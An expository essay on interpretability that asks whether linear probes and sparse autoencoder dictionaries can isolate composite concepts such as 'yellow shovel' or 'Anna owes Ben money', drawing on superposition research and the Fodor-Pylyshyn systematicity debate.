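# Whether probes and feature dictionaries can isolate composite concepts in neural networks

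## What is a composite concept, and what would it mean to isolate one?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. In much of this work, a researcher picks a concept, meaning a property that people can put into words, such as "yellow" or "written in French", and searches the network's internal numbers for a pattern that goes with it. Many of the properties that matter are composite concepts, which people define by combining simpler concepts, called parts. Examples include "yellow shovel", "Anna owes Ben money" and "deception".

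Researchers mostly search for concepts with probes and feature dictionaries. A probe is a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations, using examples labeled for the concept. A feature dictionary is a set of patterns that an algorithm learns from the same activations without labels, and that people name afterwards. Both methods have found many simple concepts. It is harder to tell whether they have found a composite such as "yellow shovel", because a detector for "shovel", or even for "beach", will also respond to many yellow shovels.

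Whether a concept is composite depends on the vocabulary of the people defining it, not on the network. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word each morning, but the person can describe a lone tree only as a "sidewalktree" with "nosidewalk". They use the example to show that such a vocabulary is wasteful. It also shows that "tree" would be the composite concept for anyone who spoke that way. We can't assume in advance that a network divides the world as English does.

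### Activations, directions and features

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers called its activation. In a language model, each layer computes one activation for every token (a word or fragment of a word). A vector of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and in large language models *d* is typically in the thousands. A direction in this space is a pattern of change in which some numbers go up and others go down in fixed proportions.

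According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store what they register about an input along such directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis its current form, a weighted sum:

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m$$

Here *x* is the activation, each *a* is the direction of one feature, each *z* is how strongly the current input expresses that feature, and *m* is the number of features. A feature is a property that the network supposedly represents, while a concept is a property that people can describe. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of feature dictionaries, likewise ties concepts to descriptions in natural language. Only the final sum is linear. The network almost certainly computes the strengths from the raw input nonlinearly, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

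Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of research notes from the AI company, reduce the hypothesis to two conditions: features combine by addition, and a stronger presence of a feature means a longer vector in the same direction. The hypothesis does not specify which features exist, so the first condition does not settle how a network represents composites. "Yellow shovel" could be the sum of "yellow" and "shovel", or it could be a feature in its own right.

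Whether a concept is composite depends on which concepts are taken as basic. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62 to 75 percent accurate at telling black pieces from white ones in the network's activations. Accuracy rose to 99 percent when researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. In those terms "black" is a composite, though it seems simple to people: a piece is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move.

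Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. "Linear" also has at least three meanings, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists: simple probes can read a concept, pushing the activation along a direction changes the output, and the activation is an additive mixture of directions. A composite may well be linear in one of these senses but not another.

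A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* features if their directions must all be at right angles. In superposition, a network stores more than *d* features by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important, but when they were rarely active, it kept more. The extra features caused interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity of the features whose directions overlap with its own.

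Because of interference, the best direction for reading a feature may differ from the direction that stores it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the storing direction the representation vector *a* and the reading direction the probe vector *b*. The reading for feature *i* is then

$$\hat{z}_i = \sum_j z_j \,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

so every other active feature *j* leaks into the measurement to the extent that its representation vector overlaps with the probe vector for *i*. In their illustration the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, yet linear probes read both perfectly, since the probe vector for each stands at right angles to the representation vector of the other. They also prove that linear reading takes room. If at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can manage with a number of dimensions proportional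 to *k* log(*m*/*k*), while a linear one needs a number that grows nearly with the square of *k*. A linear probe that fails has therefore not shown that the information is missing.

### Coloured shapes

Suppose a network sees pictures of one object each, in one of five colours (red, blue, yellow, black, white) and one of three shapes (circle, square, triangle), which makes fifteen kinds of picture. The network could use eight directions, five for colours and three for shapes, and represent a red square as "red" plus "square". Or it could use fifteen directions, one for each pair of colour and shape, so that "red square" has nothing in common with "red circle". If the objects also came in four sizes, the first scheme would need twelve directions and the second sixty.

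Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, works through examples of this sort, taken from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Olah calls a network's code local if it stores wholes and compositional if it stores reusable parts. Although the local code looks wasteful, it lets a single linear unit respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. No linear unit can do this with the compositional code. Whatever weights it gives the colours and shapes, its scores for black circle and white triangle add up to the same total as its scores for black triangle and white circle, so no threshold can have both of the first pair above it and both of the second pair below.

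Olah warns that a linear probe for "red" would succeed in the local code by adding up the three directions for red things, although it seems wrong to credit that network with a "red" feature. Conversely, in the compositional code, a probe with weight 1 on "red", weight 1 on "square" and a threshold of 1.5 picks out red squares without error, although the network has features only for the parts.

Superposition differs from composition, though people often call both "distributed representation". Composition splits things into parts that recur, whereas superposition packs many items into few neurons, whatever the items are. For example, four neurons that are each on or off have sixteen joint patterns, enough for all fifteen coloured shapes. This dense code saves neurons, but it again represents each colour-shape pair as a whole, and a linear probe can no longer pick out most colours or shapes.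 Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same representational space. Features that combine freely need a separate pattern for every combination, so *m* on-off neurons can hold only *m* of them. Items that never occur together need only one pattern each, so the same neurons can hold exponentially many. A network can mix the two when only a few features are active at a time. For example, the colours can share one group of neurons and the shapes another, so that two neurons firing together in the first group mean "green" and two in the second mean "square".

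This means that storing wholes takes less extra room than the counts, fifteen wholes against eight parts, suggest. Garg and colleagues prove an upper bound for linear reading in which the number of dimensions grows with the square of *k*, the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of *m*, the total number of features. Moving from parts to wholes raises *m* from eight to fifteen and lowers *k* from two to one. The toy example is far too small for the bound to be informative, and a network would still have to learn all the separate directions, but limited room alone does not force a network to break composites into parts.

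### What the two methods compute

The standard linear probe is a logistic classifier:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The vector *x* is the activation. The vector *w* holds one learned weight for each number in the activation, and people call its direction "the probe's direction". The number *b* is a learned offset that sets the threshold. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *p* is the resulting probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to lower the cross-entropy. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) gives this as the average of −log *p* over the examples that have the concept plus the average of −log(1 − *p*) over those that lack it. An alternative that takes less compute skips the training and sets *w* to the mean activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones.

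The most common feature dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, define it by an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$L = \text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

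The encoder takes an activation *x* and returns *f*, which lists how active each latent (a learned unit of the dictionary) is. The weights in *W<sub>e</sub>* detect each latent. The encoder subtracts the offset *b<sub>d</sub>* and the decoder adds it back, while *b<sub>e</sub>* sets each latent's threshold. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which keeps most latents at zero. In the decoder, the columns of *W<sub>d</sub>* are the dictionary's directions, one per latent, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The loss *L* combines the squared reconstruction error with a penalty on the sum of all latent activity, averaged over the training activations, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

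Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The loss rewards short descriptions, not correspondence to human concepts. One latent for "red triangle" can therefore achieve a lower loss than separate latents for "red" and "triangle", as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

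### Kinds of composite

A conjunction holds when all its parts hold. For example, something is a yellow shovel if it is both yellow and a shovel. But a picture with more than one object can contain both "yellow" and "shovel" without containing a yellow shovel, such as a picture of a yellow bucket beside a red shovel.

Other Boolean combinations use "or" and "not", such as "in French or about law, but not both". As with the black circles and white triangles, if the activation holds the two parts only as a sum, no linear probe can pick out the texts with exactly one of the properties. A linear probe that succeeded would therefore suggest that the network has computed something beyond the parts, whereas success on a plain conjunction would not.

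Some modifiers change what the noun refers to instead of adding a property to it. A yellow shovel is a shovel that is yellow, but a fake gun is typically not a gun. What "fake" takes away depends on the noun, since a fake passport may still be a real booklet. Treating "fake gun" as the overlap of fake things and guns is therefore wrong, and representing it as the sum of a fixed "fake" direction and a fixed "gun" direction may be wrong too.

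The parts of a relation have roles. "Anna owes Ben money" and "Ben owes Anna money" have the same parts but different meanings, so even a complete list of the parts leaves out who owes whom.

Other concepts are broad and have disputed definitions. Deception is the one that most concerns people who work on AI. It roughly means intentionally causing someone else to believe something false, but people disagree about whether a misleading true statement, silence, or a bluff at poker counts. Unlike a detector for yellow shovels, a deception detector can fail by matching one reasonable definition and missing another, and which one it matches depends on how the training data was labeled.

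### How a network might hold a composite

The network might represent a composite concept as a sum of parts. Labels such as "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may then share one latent for "yellow" and differ in the rest. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that an evaluation that matches each label to exactly one latent cannot recover this structure. Failing to find a single "yellow throat" latent would therefore be weak evidence that the network does not represent the concept.

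A network might give a composite concept its own direction. Bricken and colleagues found separate latents for "the" in physics texts and "the" in mathematics texts, and they suggest why the network itself might represent such pairs separately. With one feature for "the" and another for physics, the model could only add their effects, favouring words that follow "the" and words common in physics. A feature for the pair allows a sharper prediction of the noun phrases that follow "the" in a physics text. The researchers concede that the penalty in the loss may be producing some of these pairs, so the latents alone do not show whether the network gives the pairs their own directions. A network could also do both, storing the sum of the parts' directions plus an interaction term, a component that appears only when the parts occur together.

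If a network represents a scene by adding together directions for its colours and shapes, a red circle and a blue square give the same sum as a blue circle and a red square. To tell these scenes apart without a separate direction for each colour-shape pair, the network needs a bound structure that marks which colour goes with which shape. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) ask what mechanisms could do this in a network whose activations are weighted sums.

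Finally, the network may not have computed the composite yet at the layer being probed. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Işık, 2026), sketches a layer that checks its input for "Michael", for "Jordan" and for "Michael Jordan", and then adds "plays basketball" to the activation. A ReLU unit with weight 1 on each name and an offset of −1 can check for the full name, since it outputs 1 when both names are present and 0 otherwise. This is a teaching example and not a measurement of any model, but it shows that whether the composite exists can depend on the layer. A probe that detects "Michael Jordan" just before this layer computes the conjunction itself, because the network has not yet done so.

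### Four requirements

Much of the disagreement about these methods comes from people setting different standards for what counts as isolating a concept. Four requirements cover most of these standards: a probe or feature should detect the concept, reject inputs that contain only some of its parts, transfer to new kinds of input, and pick out something the model uses. Someone who wants an alarm for deceptive answers might not need the last requirement, but someone who wants to explain why a model deceived does.

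A method detects a concept if it responds when the concept is present. Anthropic calls the probability of this a latent's sensitivity, and calls the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active its specificity. Specificity is easier to check, because one can look at the inputs that activate the latent. Measuring sensitivity required a sample of texts that contain the concept, so the researchers had Claude rate 160,000 snippets for their relevance to each of four concepts. This still yielded too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to judge the sensitivity of the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Conjunctions make this shortage worse, because a conjunction can't be more common than its rarest part. The researchers also saw some evidence that several latents together cover a broad topic, in which case detection should be tested for the group rather than a single latent.

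Rejection of parts means the method gives a negative result when only one part is present, or when all the parts are present but in the wrong arrangement. The test cases depend on the kind of composite.

| Kind | Should trigger the detector | Should not |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction: yellow shovel | A yellow shovel on grass | A red shovel; a yellow bucket beside a red shovel |
| Exactly one of "French" and "about law" | A recipe in French | A statute in French; a recipe in English |
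| Modifier: fake gun | A replica pistol | A real pistol; a fake passport |
| Relation: Anna owes Ben money | Anna has yet to repay Ben's loan | Ben has yet to repay Anna's loan |
| Disputed: deception | A seller conceals a fault from a buyer | An honest mistake; a news report about a fraud |

Ordinary test sets rarely contain such cases. A detector that responds to shovels of any color scores 100 percent when tested on yellow shovels and random objects that include no other shovels. On equal numbers of yellow shovels, red shovels, yellow buckets and red buckets, its score drops to 75 percent, which still looks fairly good.

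A probe can score well by detecting something that only correlates with its concept, as an experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues shows. They trained probes for 148 objects, such as "horse", on the activations of an image classifier, and collected pictures without the object that each probe had wrongly accepted. They then trained a second probe for each object, using those pictures as the positive examples. Although these second probes were trained without any correctly labelled positives, they averaged 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. The study covers one vision network and small training sets, and its concepts are simple ones with correlates such as typical surroundings. The problem should be at least as bad for composite concepts, because every instance of a composite is also an instance of its parts, as every yellow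 shovel is a shovel.

Transfer means that the method works on combinations and contexts that were absent from its training data. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) describes compositional generalisation as the handling of novel combinations of known elements. For coloured shapes, one would train on fourteen of the fifteen pairs and test on the remaining one. For "Anna owes Ben money", one would change the names and the wording. For deception, one would change the whole situation, for example from a sales pitch to a forged lab report. These tests are partly meant to rule out memorisation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control in which researchers give words random labels and check how well a probe learns them. Linear probes do comparatively badly at this, which counts in their favour, though the control suits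 properties of single words better than properties of sentences.

Use means that the method picks out something the network's own behaviour depends on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers compiled a rich catalogue of information present in activations between 2016 and 2019, but they caution that drawing conclusions from its presence takes care. Belinkov reports that probes could learn to predict a property from the activations even when it had the same value in every training example and so could not help the network with its task. Researchers usually test for use by removing or adding a direction in the activations and watching the output. The direction that classifies best may not be the one the network's behaviour depends on. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the plain difference of means to trace causes, on the ground that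 it influences outputs more than the directions of logistic probes do, but switches to a corrected direction to measure accuracy.

An intervention on a composite concept needs controls for the concept's parts. Suppose a researcher removes the "yellow shovel" direction and the model stops mentioning yellow shovels. If it also stops mentioning yellow buckets, the direction was at least partly "yellow", and the network was using that part.

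## How does a neural representation differ from a formula or a sentence?

A written formula contains its parts, so anyone who writes "A&B" has also written "A" and can delete the rest. An activation is a list of numbers, and when a network represents a yellow shovel, no segment of that list has to stand for "yellow". Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about this difference for years before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. Their argument still matters for probes and feature dictionaries because both sides had to specify what it takes for a representation to have parts.

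### Parts inside a formula

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind as a network of simple connected units. They preferred what they called Classical models, in which thinking consists of operations on symbols, as in an ordinary computer.

Two claims define a Classical model. The first is that complex representations contain simpler ones as parts, and that the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. The second is that mental processes respond to this structure. For example, a rule that turns anything of the form P&Q into P turns "A&B" into "A" and "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)" into "(A or B or C)", because it depends only on the form.

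Fodor and Pylyshyn mean both claims literally. The relation between part and whole has to correspond to some physical relation in the brain or machine, and this physical structure has to cause the system's behaviour. A system that stored formulas but whose behaviour was caused by something else would not count. This resembles the requirement of use from the previous section but is stricter, because the system must use the parts of the representation and not just the whole.

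Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the difference with two machines that both infer A from A&B. The Classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on it, the machine writes P. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" with a connection to a node labelled "A", so that exciting the first excites the second. The expression "A&B" on the tape contains the expression "A", but the "A&B" node does not contain the "A" node. Only the node's label has parts, and changing the labels would not affect how the network runs.

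Similarly, if someone looks at the inputs that activate a latent in a feature dictionary and names it "yellow shovel", the two-word label is no evidence that the latent's direction has two parts. Nor is the fact that the direction involves thousands of neurons. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a representation has constituents only if its parts are themselves meaningful, and a pattern can spread over any number of neurons without having meaningful parts.

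### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument against connectionism starts from the observation that anyone who knows English and can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book might be able to say only one of these, because one can memorise any phrase without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the speaker's ability systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others.

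Anyone who knows English grammar and understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "The girl loves John", because "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and the grammar allows a noun phrase on either side of a transitive verb. Thought seems to be systematic in the same way, since people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the two mental representations must consist of the same parts, arranged differently. The mind would then be a symbol system with a "language of thought", and a neural network could at most be the hardware that runs it.

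They also had an older argument, based on the unlimited number of thoughts that people can have. They set it aside because a connectionist can simply deny that the number is unlimited, but would find it much harder to deny that people who understand one of the sentences about John also understand the other.

*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge to connectionism as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain why thought is systematic, it fails as a theory of the mind's architecture. If it explains this by building a language of thought out of network units, it isn't an alternative to the language of thought.

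If a network stored each of the fifteen coloured shapes as a whole, along its own direction, it could learn "red square" without learning "red circle". So if a network handles "Ben owes Anna money" whenever it handles "Anna owes Ben money", that is some evidence that its representations share parts. But it is weak evidence about how the network stores those parts, and even weaker if training included both sentences.

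Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that the argument proves too much. Everyone agrees that a neural network can implement a Turing machine (with a finite tape), and that a Turing machine can work with structured symbols. But the argument makes no exception for such networks, so if it were sound, they couldn't have structured representations either, which is false. Defenders could reply that the argument applies only to non-Classical systems, which excludes these networks. Chalmers answers that the argument then assumes its conclusion, that structured representations require Classical parts.

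Chalmers argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn go wrong when they consider a network with one unit per concept and briefly assert that nothing changes if each concept is a pattern over many units. A network with one unit per concept can only represent a combination by switching on the relevant units, so "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl" come out identical. When concepts are patterns over many units, the pattern for "John" can change with John's place in the sentence, in which case no fixed pattern "always and only" represents John. Chalmers takes this to be how networks can represent structure. It also means that a concept may not correspond to a single direction, so a probe for "John" trained on sentences where John is the subject might miss him as the object.

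### Parts that are recoverable but not present

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder named the two possibilities in 1990. A scheme has concatenative compositionality if representing the whole involves physically producing the representations of its parts, as in writing. It has functional compositionality if reliable procedures can compute the whole from its parts and recover the parts from the whole, whether or not the parts appear in it.

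Encoding a formula as a number is a simple case of the second kind. Suppose A is numbered 1, & is 2 and B is 3, and the numbers of a formula's symbols, in order, become the exponents of the primes 2, 3 and 5. Then "A&B" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2250, and "B&A" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. No digit of 2250 stands for A, but factoring the number recovers the formula exactly.

Critics could accept all this and still doubt that a network could use such a code without first unpacking it. If they were right, the code would only be a way to store symbols, and the network would still compute on the unpacked symbols. Chalmers designed an experiment in 1990 to test this. He used five words each for subject, verb and object, which gave 125 active sentences like "John loves Michael" and 125 passive ones like "Michael is loved by John". Each word had a code of 13 numbers.

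A network called a recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, then learned to compress the sentences. It took in three codes at a time (39 numbers), passed them through a hidden layer of 13 units and was trained to reproduce the original 39 as output. For nested phrases, the 13 numbers for a phrase went back in as one of the three inputs. Each sentence, active or passive, ended up with a single code of 13 numbers, and the RAAM could decode all 250 correctly.

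A second network, also with 13 hidden units, learned to turn the code of an active sentence into the code of its passive counterpart. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50, and its output decoded to the right passive sentence every time. Turning passives into actives worked equally well. Nothing extracted "John" or "Michael" from the code during the process. A network that had only memorised its 75 pairs should have done no better than chance on the new ones, so Chalmers concludes that the network was sensitive to the structure of the sentences.

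The result is clear but narrow in scope, because the test sentences were new to the second network but the RAAM had already been trained on all of them. The follow-up paper, *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, reports that when Chalmers trained the RAAM on only a random sample of sentences, it generalised to new ones to a limited extent. The paper attributes this to the codes he chose for the words, not to the architecture, and reports 100 percent generalisation with other codes.

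The test sentences were also new only as combinations. Because the 75 training sentences were drawn at random from the 125, every name had almost certainly appeared in training as both subject and object. A harder test is strong systematicity, the ability to handle a word in a grammatical position where it never appeared in training. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argues that the feedforward and recurrent networks in the literature could not demonstrate this ability, and that the contrast between concatenative and functional compositionality is not the critical issue. This seems right for behaviour, since either kind of scheme can fail on a word in an unfamiliar position.

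The most awkward objection came from Imre Balogh's 1994 thesis, which found that the RAAM's codes, offered by Chalmers as an alternative to symbols in slots, were largely symbols in slots themselves. Balogh switched off the units of the codes one at a time and recorded which words the decoder then got wrong. Particular groups of units held the contents of particular positions in the sentence, with some overlap, and a separate unit marked the sentence as active or passive. If every unit had contributed a little to every word, switching off any one of them should have caused some errors throughout the sentence.

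Balogh concluded that the experiment had not shown what Chalmers claimed. But the second network still performed its transformation in one pass, without a separate extraction step, so Chalmers may have been right about the process and wrong about the code. A harder task might also have produced a less tidy code. Still, the episode shows the risk of inferring the form of a representation from the abilities of the network that uses it.

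### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, took the opposite route and designed a code by hand, so that nobody needs to guess its form. The code represents a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "Anna owes Ben money", Anna fills the role of debtor and Ben fills the role of creditor. Suppose they have these vectors:

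| Fillers | Roles |
|---|---|
| Anna = (1, 1) | debtor = (0.6, 0.8) |
| Ben = (1, −1) | creditor = (0.8, −0.6) |

Adding up the fillers gives (2, 0) whoever owes whom. The tensor product of a filler and a role, written ⊗, instead multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. Smolensky represents the whole structure as the sum of these products:

$$T = \text{Anna} \otimes \text{debtor} + \text{Ben} \otimes \text{creditor} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.2 \\ -0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

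If Ben owes Anna money, the bottom row becomes (0.2, −1.4), so the two situations no longer look alike. None of the four numbers represents only Anna or only the debtor role.

Multiplying *T* by the debtor vector recovers the debtor. The top row gives 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1, so the result is (1, 1), Anna's vector. Multiplying *T* by the creditor vector gives (1, −1), Ben's vector. This works because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so multiplying by one of them returns that role's filler unchanged and removes the other filler.

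If the role vectors overlap, multiplying by one of them returns a mixture of Anna and Ben. Suppose debtor is (1, 0) and creditor is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by the debtor vector now yields (1.6, 0.4), which is Anna plus 0.6 times Ben. Multiplying instead by (1, −0.75), which has a product of 1 with the debtor role and 0 with the creditor role, returns exactly (1, 1), the vector for Anna. Penn's lecture slides, *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, list both conditions for recovery: the role vectors are at right angles and of length 1, or they are at least linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The corrected vector serves the same purpose as the probe vectors of Garg and colleagues.

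A linear probe could read such a code without multiplying matrices. Anna ⊗ debtor, written as a list, is (0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the list for "Anna owes Ben money" is 2, and its dot product with the list for "Ben owes Anna money" is 0. So "Anna is the debtor" has its own direction, even though the code consists entirely of reusable parts. "Anna" has two directions, one as debtor and one as creditor.

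Smolensky claims that the parts can be extracted with complete accuracy if the structure is within the network's capacity, and that the code degrades gradually beyond that. But the capacity needed grows quickly with nesting. If fillers have 100 numbers and roles have 10, binding a filler to a role takes 1,000 numbers, and binding the result to a further role, as in "Carla believes that Anna owes Ben money", takes 10,000.

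Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected the scheme in 1990. They held that a process can respond to a structure only if the structure's parts are present. When a sentence contains the word "John", the word is present and can have effects, but the parts of a tensor product are, in their term, "imaginary". The vectors for Anna and for the debtor role exist in the theorist's calculation, while the machine contains only the four numbers in *T*.

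This objection is less decisive than it sounds, because whether the parts occur in the code depends on the choice of role vectors. With debtor = (1, 0) and creditor = (0, 1), the left column of *T* is Anna's vector and the right column is Ben's, so the code is a pair of slots and the parts are clearly present. Rotating the role vectors turns the slots back into the mixed code above. The rotation does not change what an unconstrained linear probe can read, but it could affect the network, since functions like ReLU act on each neuron separately. It is therefore more sensible to ask which combinations of numbers affect the network's later steps, and answering that requires interventions.

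Their second complaint was that showing how a network *could* be systematic misses the point. They argued that thought is systematic by a law of nature, whereas the same architecture would equally allow a network that represents "a loves b" if and only if it represents something unrelated. Chalmers replies that a human brain wired slightly differently might not be systematic either, and nobody takes this to show that human thought is systematic by accident. He instead asks for a property that makes any network with it systematic, and an account of how development reliably produces that property. He concedes that connectionists had so far supplied only the property.

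The two camps never settled the matter. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists networks that supposedly met the challenge and says it was generally unclear whether they did. After Smolensky announced that he had solved the problem in principle, Fodor replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) that the solution still didn't work. The dispute gives anyone who probes a trained network another reason to test whether the network uses what the probe finds, since a probe may recover part of a composite concept from an activation even if the network never does.

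### Meanings that do not add up

In the examples so far, anyone who knows who fills which role knows what the sentence means. But for many ordinary phrases, even a perfect record of the parts will not give the composite concept.

The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith gave the standard example in 1981, as an objection to the theory that people represent a concept by its typical examples. A guppy is not a typical pet or a typical fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. In fuzzy logic, which deals in degrees of truth, the usual rule is that a conjunction is only as true as its least true part. Under that rule, a guppy can't be a better example of a pet fish than it is of a pet.

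Adding does no better. Here are some invented scores for how typical each animal is:

| Animal | Pet | Fish | Lower score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Salmon | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Taking the lower of the two scores ranks the guppy first, though with a mediocre 0.4. Adding the scores ranks it last, and no positive weights for "pet" and "fish" would put it above both the salmon and the dog. A linear detector that used only these two scores would have the same problem.

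Membership in the category "pet fish" avoids this problem, because pet fish are exactly the things that are both pets and fish, and a classifier with yes-or-no labels has an ordinary conjunction to learn. The problem arises with typicality and with the other things people know about pet fish but not about pets or about fish, such as that they live in bowls. Representing these things would help a network predict text, but it would need an interaction term or a separate feature to do so. Whether a probe has found "pet fish" therefore depends on whether its builder meant only membership or also typicality and this other knowledge.

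Adjectives complicate even category membership. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) test language models on whether a phrase implies its parts. A red car is a car, a vehicle and a red vehicle. A small elephant is an elephant and an animal but not a small animal, because it is only small for an elephant. An alleged thief may not be a thief. Linear classifiers trained on the models' activations predicted such implications better than chance, even though the models' own answers were erratic.

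It makes sense to look for one direction for "red" that is present whatever the noun. "Small" depends on the usual size of the things the noun describes, so a fixed direction for it would have to mean something like "below average size for its kind". "Alleged" leaves open whether the noun applies at all.

Whether a fixed vector could stand for "fake" depends on what else the network represents. Suppose it has a feature for "serves its purpose", which is present for guns that fire and passports that officials accept. Subtracting this feature would turn both into fakes. If the network instead represents "fires" and "officially valid" separately, with no shared component, no single subtraction would work for both. "Fake" would have to act as a function of the noun, such as a matrix that multiplies the noun's vector. In either case, a probe for fakes might succeed by detecting words like "replica"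 and "counterfeit", so its success would not show how the network combines the meanings.

### Words and directions do not line up

These cases make it risky to assume that a network has one direction for each word. In Smolensky's code, a single name needs a separate direction for each role, and in Chalmers's view of networks in general, it may need a slightly different pattern for every context. Earlier examples also support this, such as the separate latents that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. If someone removes one direction for "John" and the model can still identify John, they may have removed only the direction for John as a subject.

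A long phrase may need only one direction. "The capital of France" combines a relation and a country, but a network that has worked out the answer could then use its feature for Paris and discard the other two. A smaller example is "turncoat", which is built from "turn" and "coat" although a turncoat is not a coat. Dhar and colleagues use such compounds to check whether models wrongly infer, for example, that a turncoat is a coat.

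Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves insist that a complex thought does not imply a complex representation. Both sides in their dispute could agree that the thought "P and Q" has P as a part, and still disagree about whether the state that represents the thought has parts. So if a probe finds a single direction for a composite concept, with no trace of the concept's parts, that direction may be exactly how the network represents it.

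### Fitting formulas to neurons

One can also start with a neuron and look for the formula that best describes it, as Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas did in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020). Earlier work had matched each neuron in an image classifier to a single concept, such as "water". Mu and Andreas allowed combinations of concepts with "and", "or" and "not", which produced descriptions such as "(water or river) and not blue".

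They used pictures in which people had marked the regions that show each object, material or colour. A neuron counted as active wherever its activation was among its highest 0.5 percent. The score for a formula was the overlap between the neuron's active regions and the regions where the formula is true:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area where both hold}}{\text{area where at least one holds}}$$

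A perfect description scores 1. There are too many possible formulas to try every one, so the search kept the best few at each length and extended those by one concept at a time.

The average score over the neurons in the last convolutional layer was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68 percent. Some increase was almost inevitable, because a search that allows longer formulas also includes the shorter ones. Mu and Andreas inspected a sample by hand and judged that 69 percent of the neurons responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while the others responded to largely unrelated things.

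But 0.099 is a poor fit. If the neuron and its formula cover equal areas, the formula is true in only about 18 percent of the neuron's active area. This may be partly because the cut-off keeps only the highest activations, or because the vocabulary lacks the right concepts. Single neurons are also unlikely to match a formula well if the network keeps its features in superposition. The formula is at best a rough summary of when the neuron is active, and its "and" and "not", like the label on Fodor and Pylyshyn's node, need not correspond to any step inside the network.

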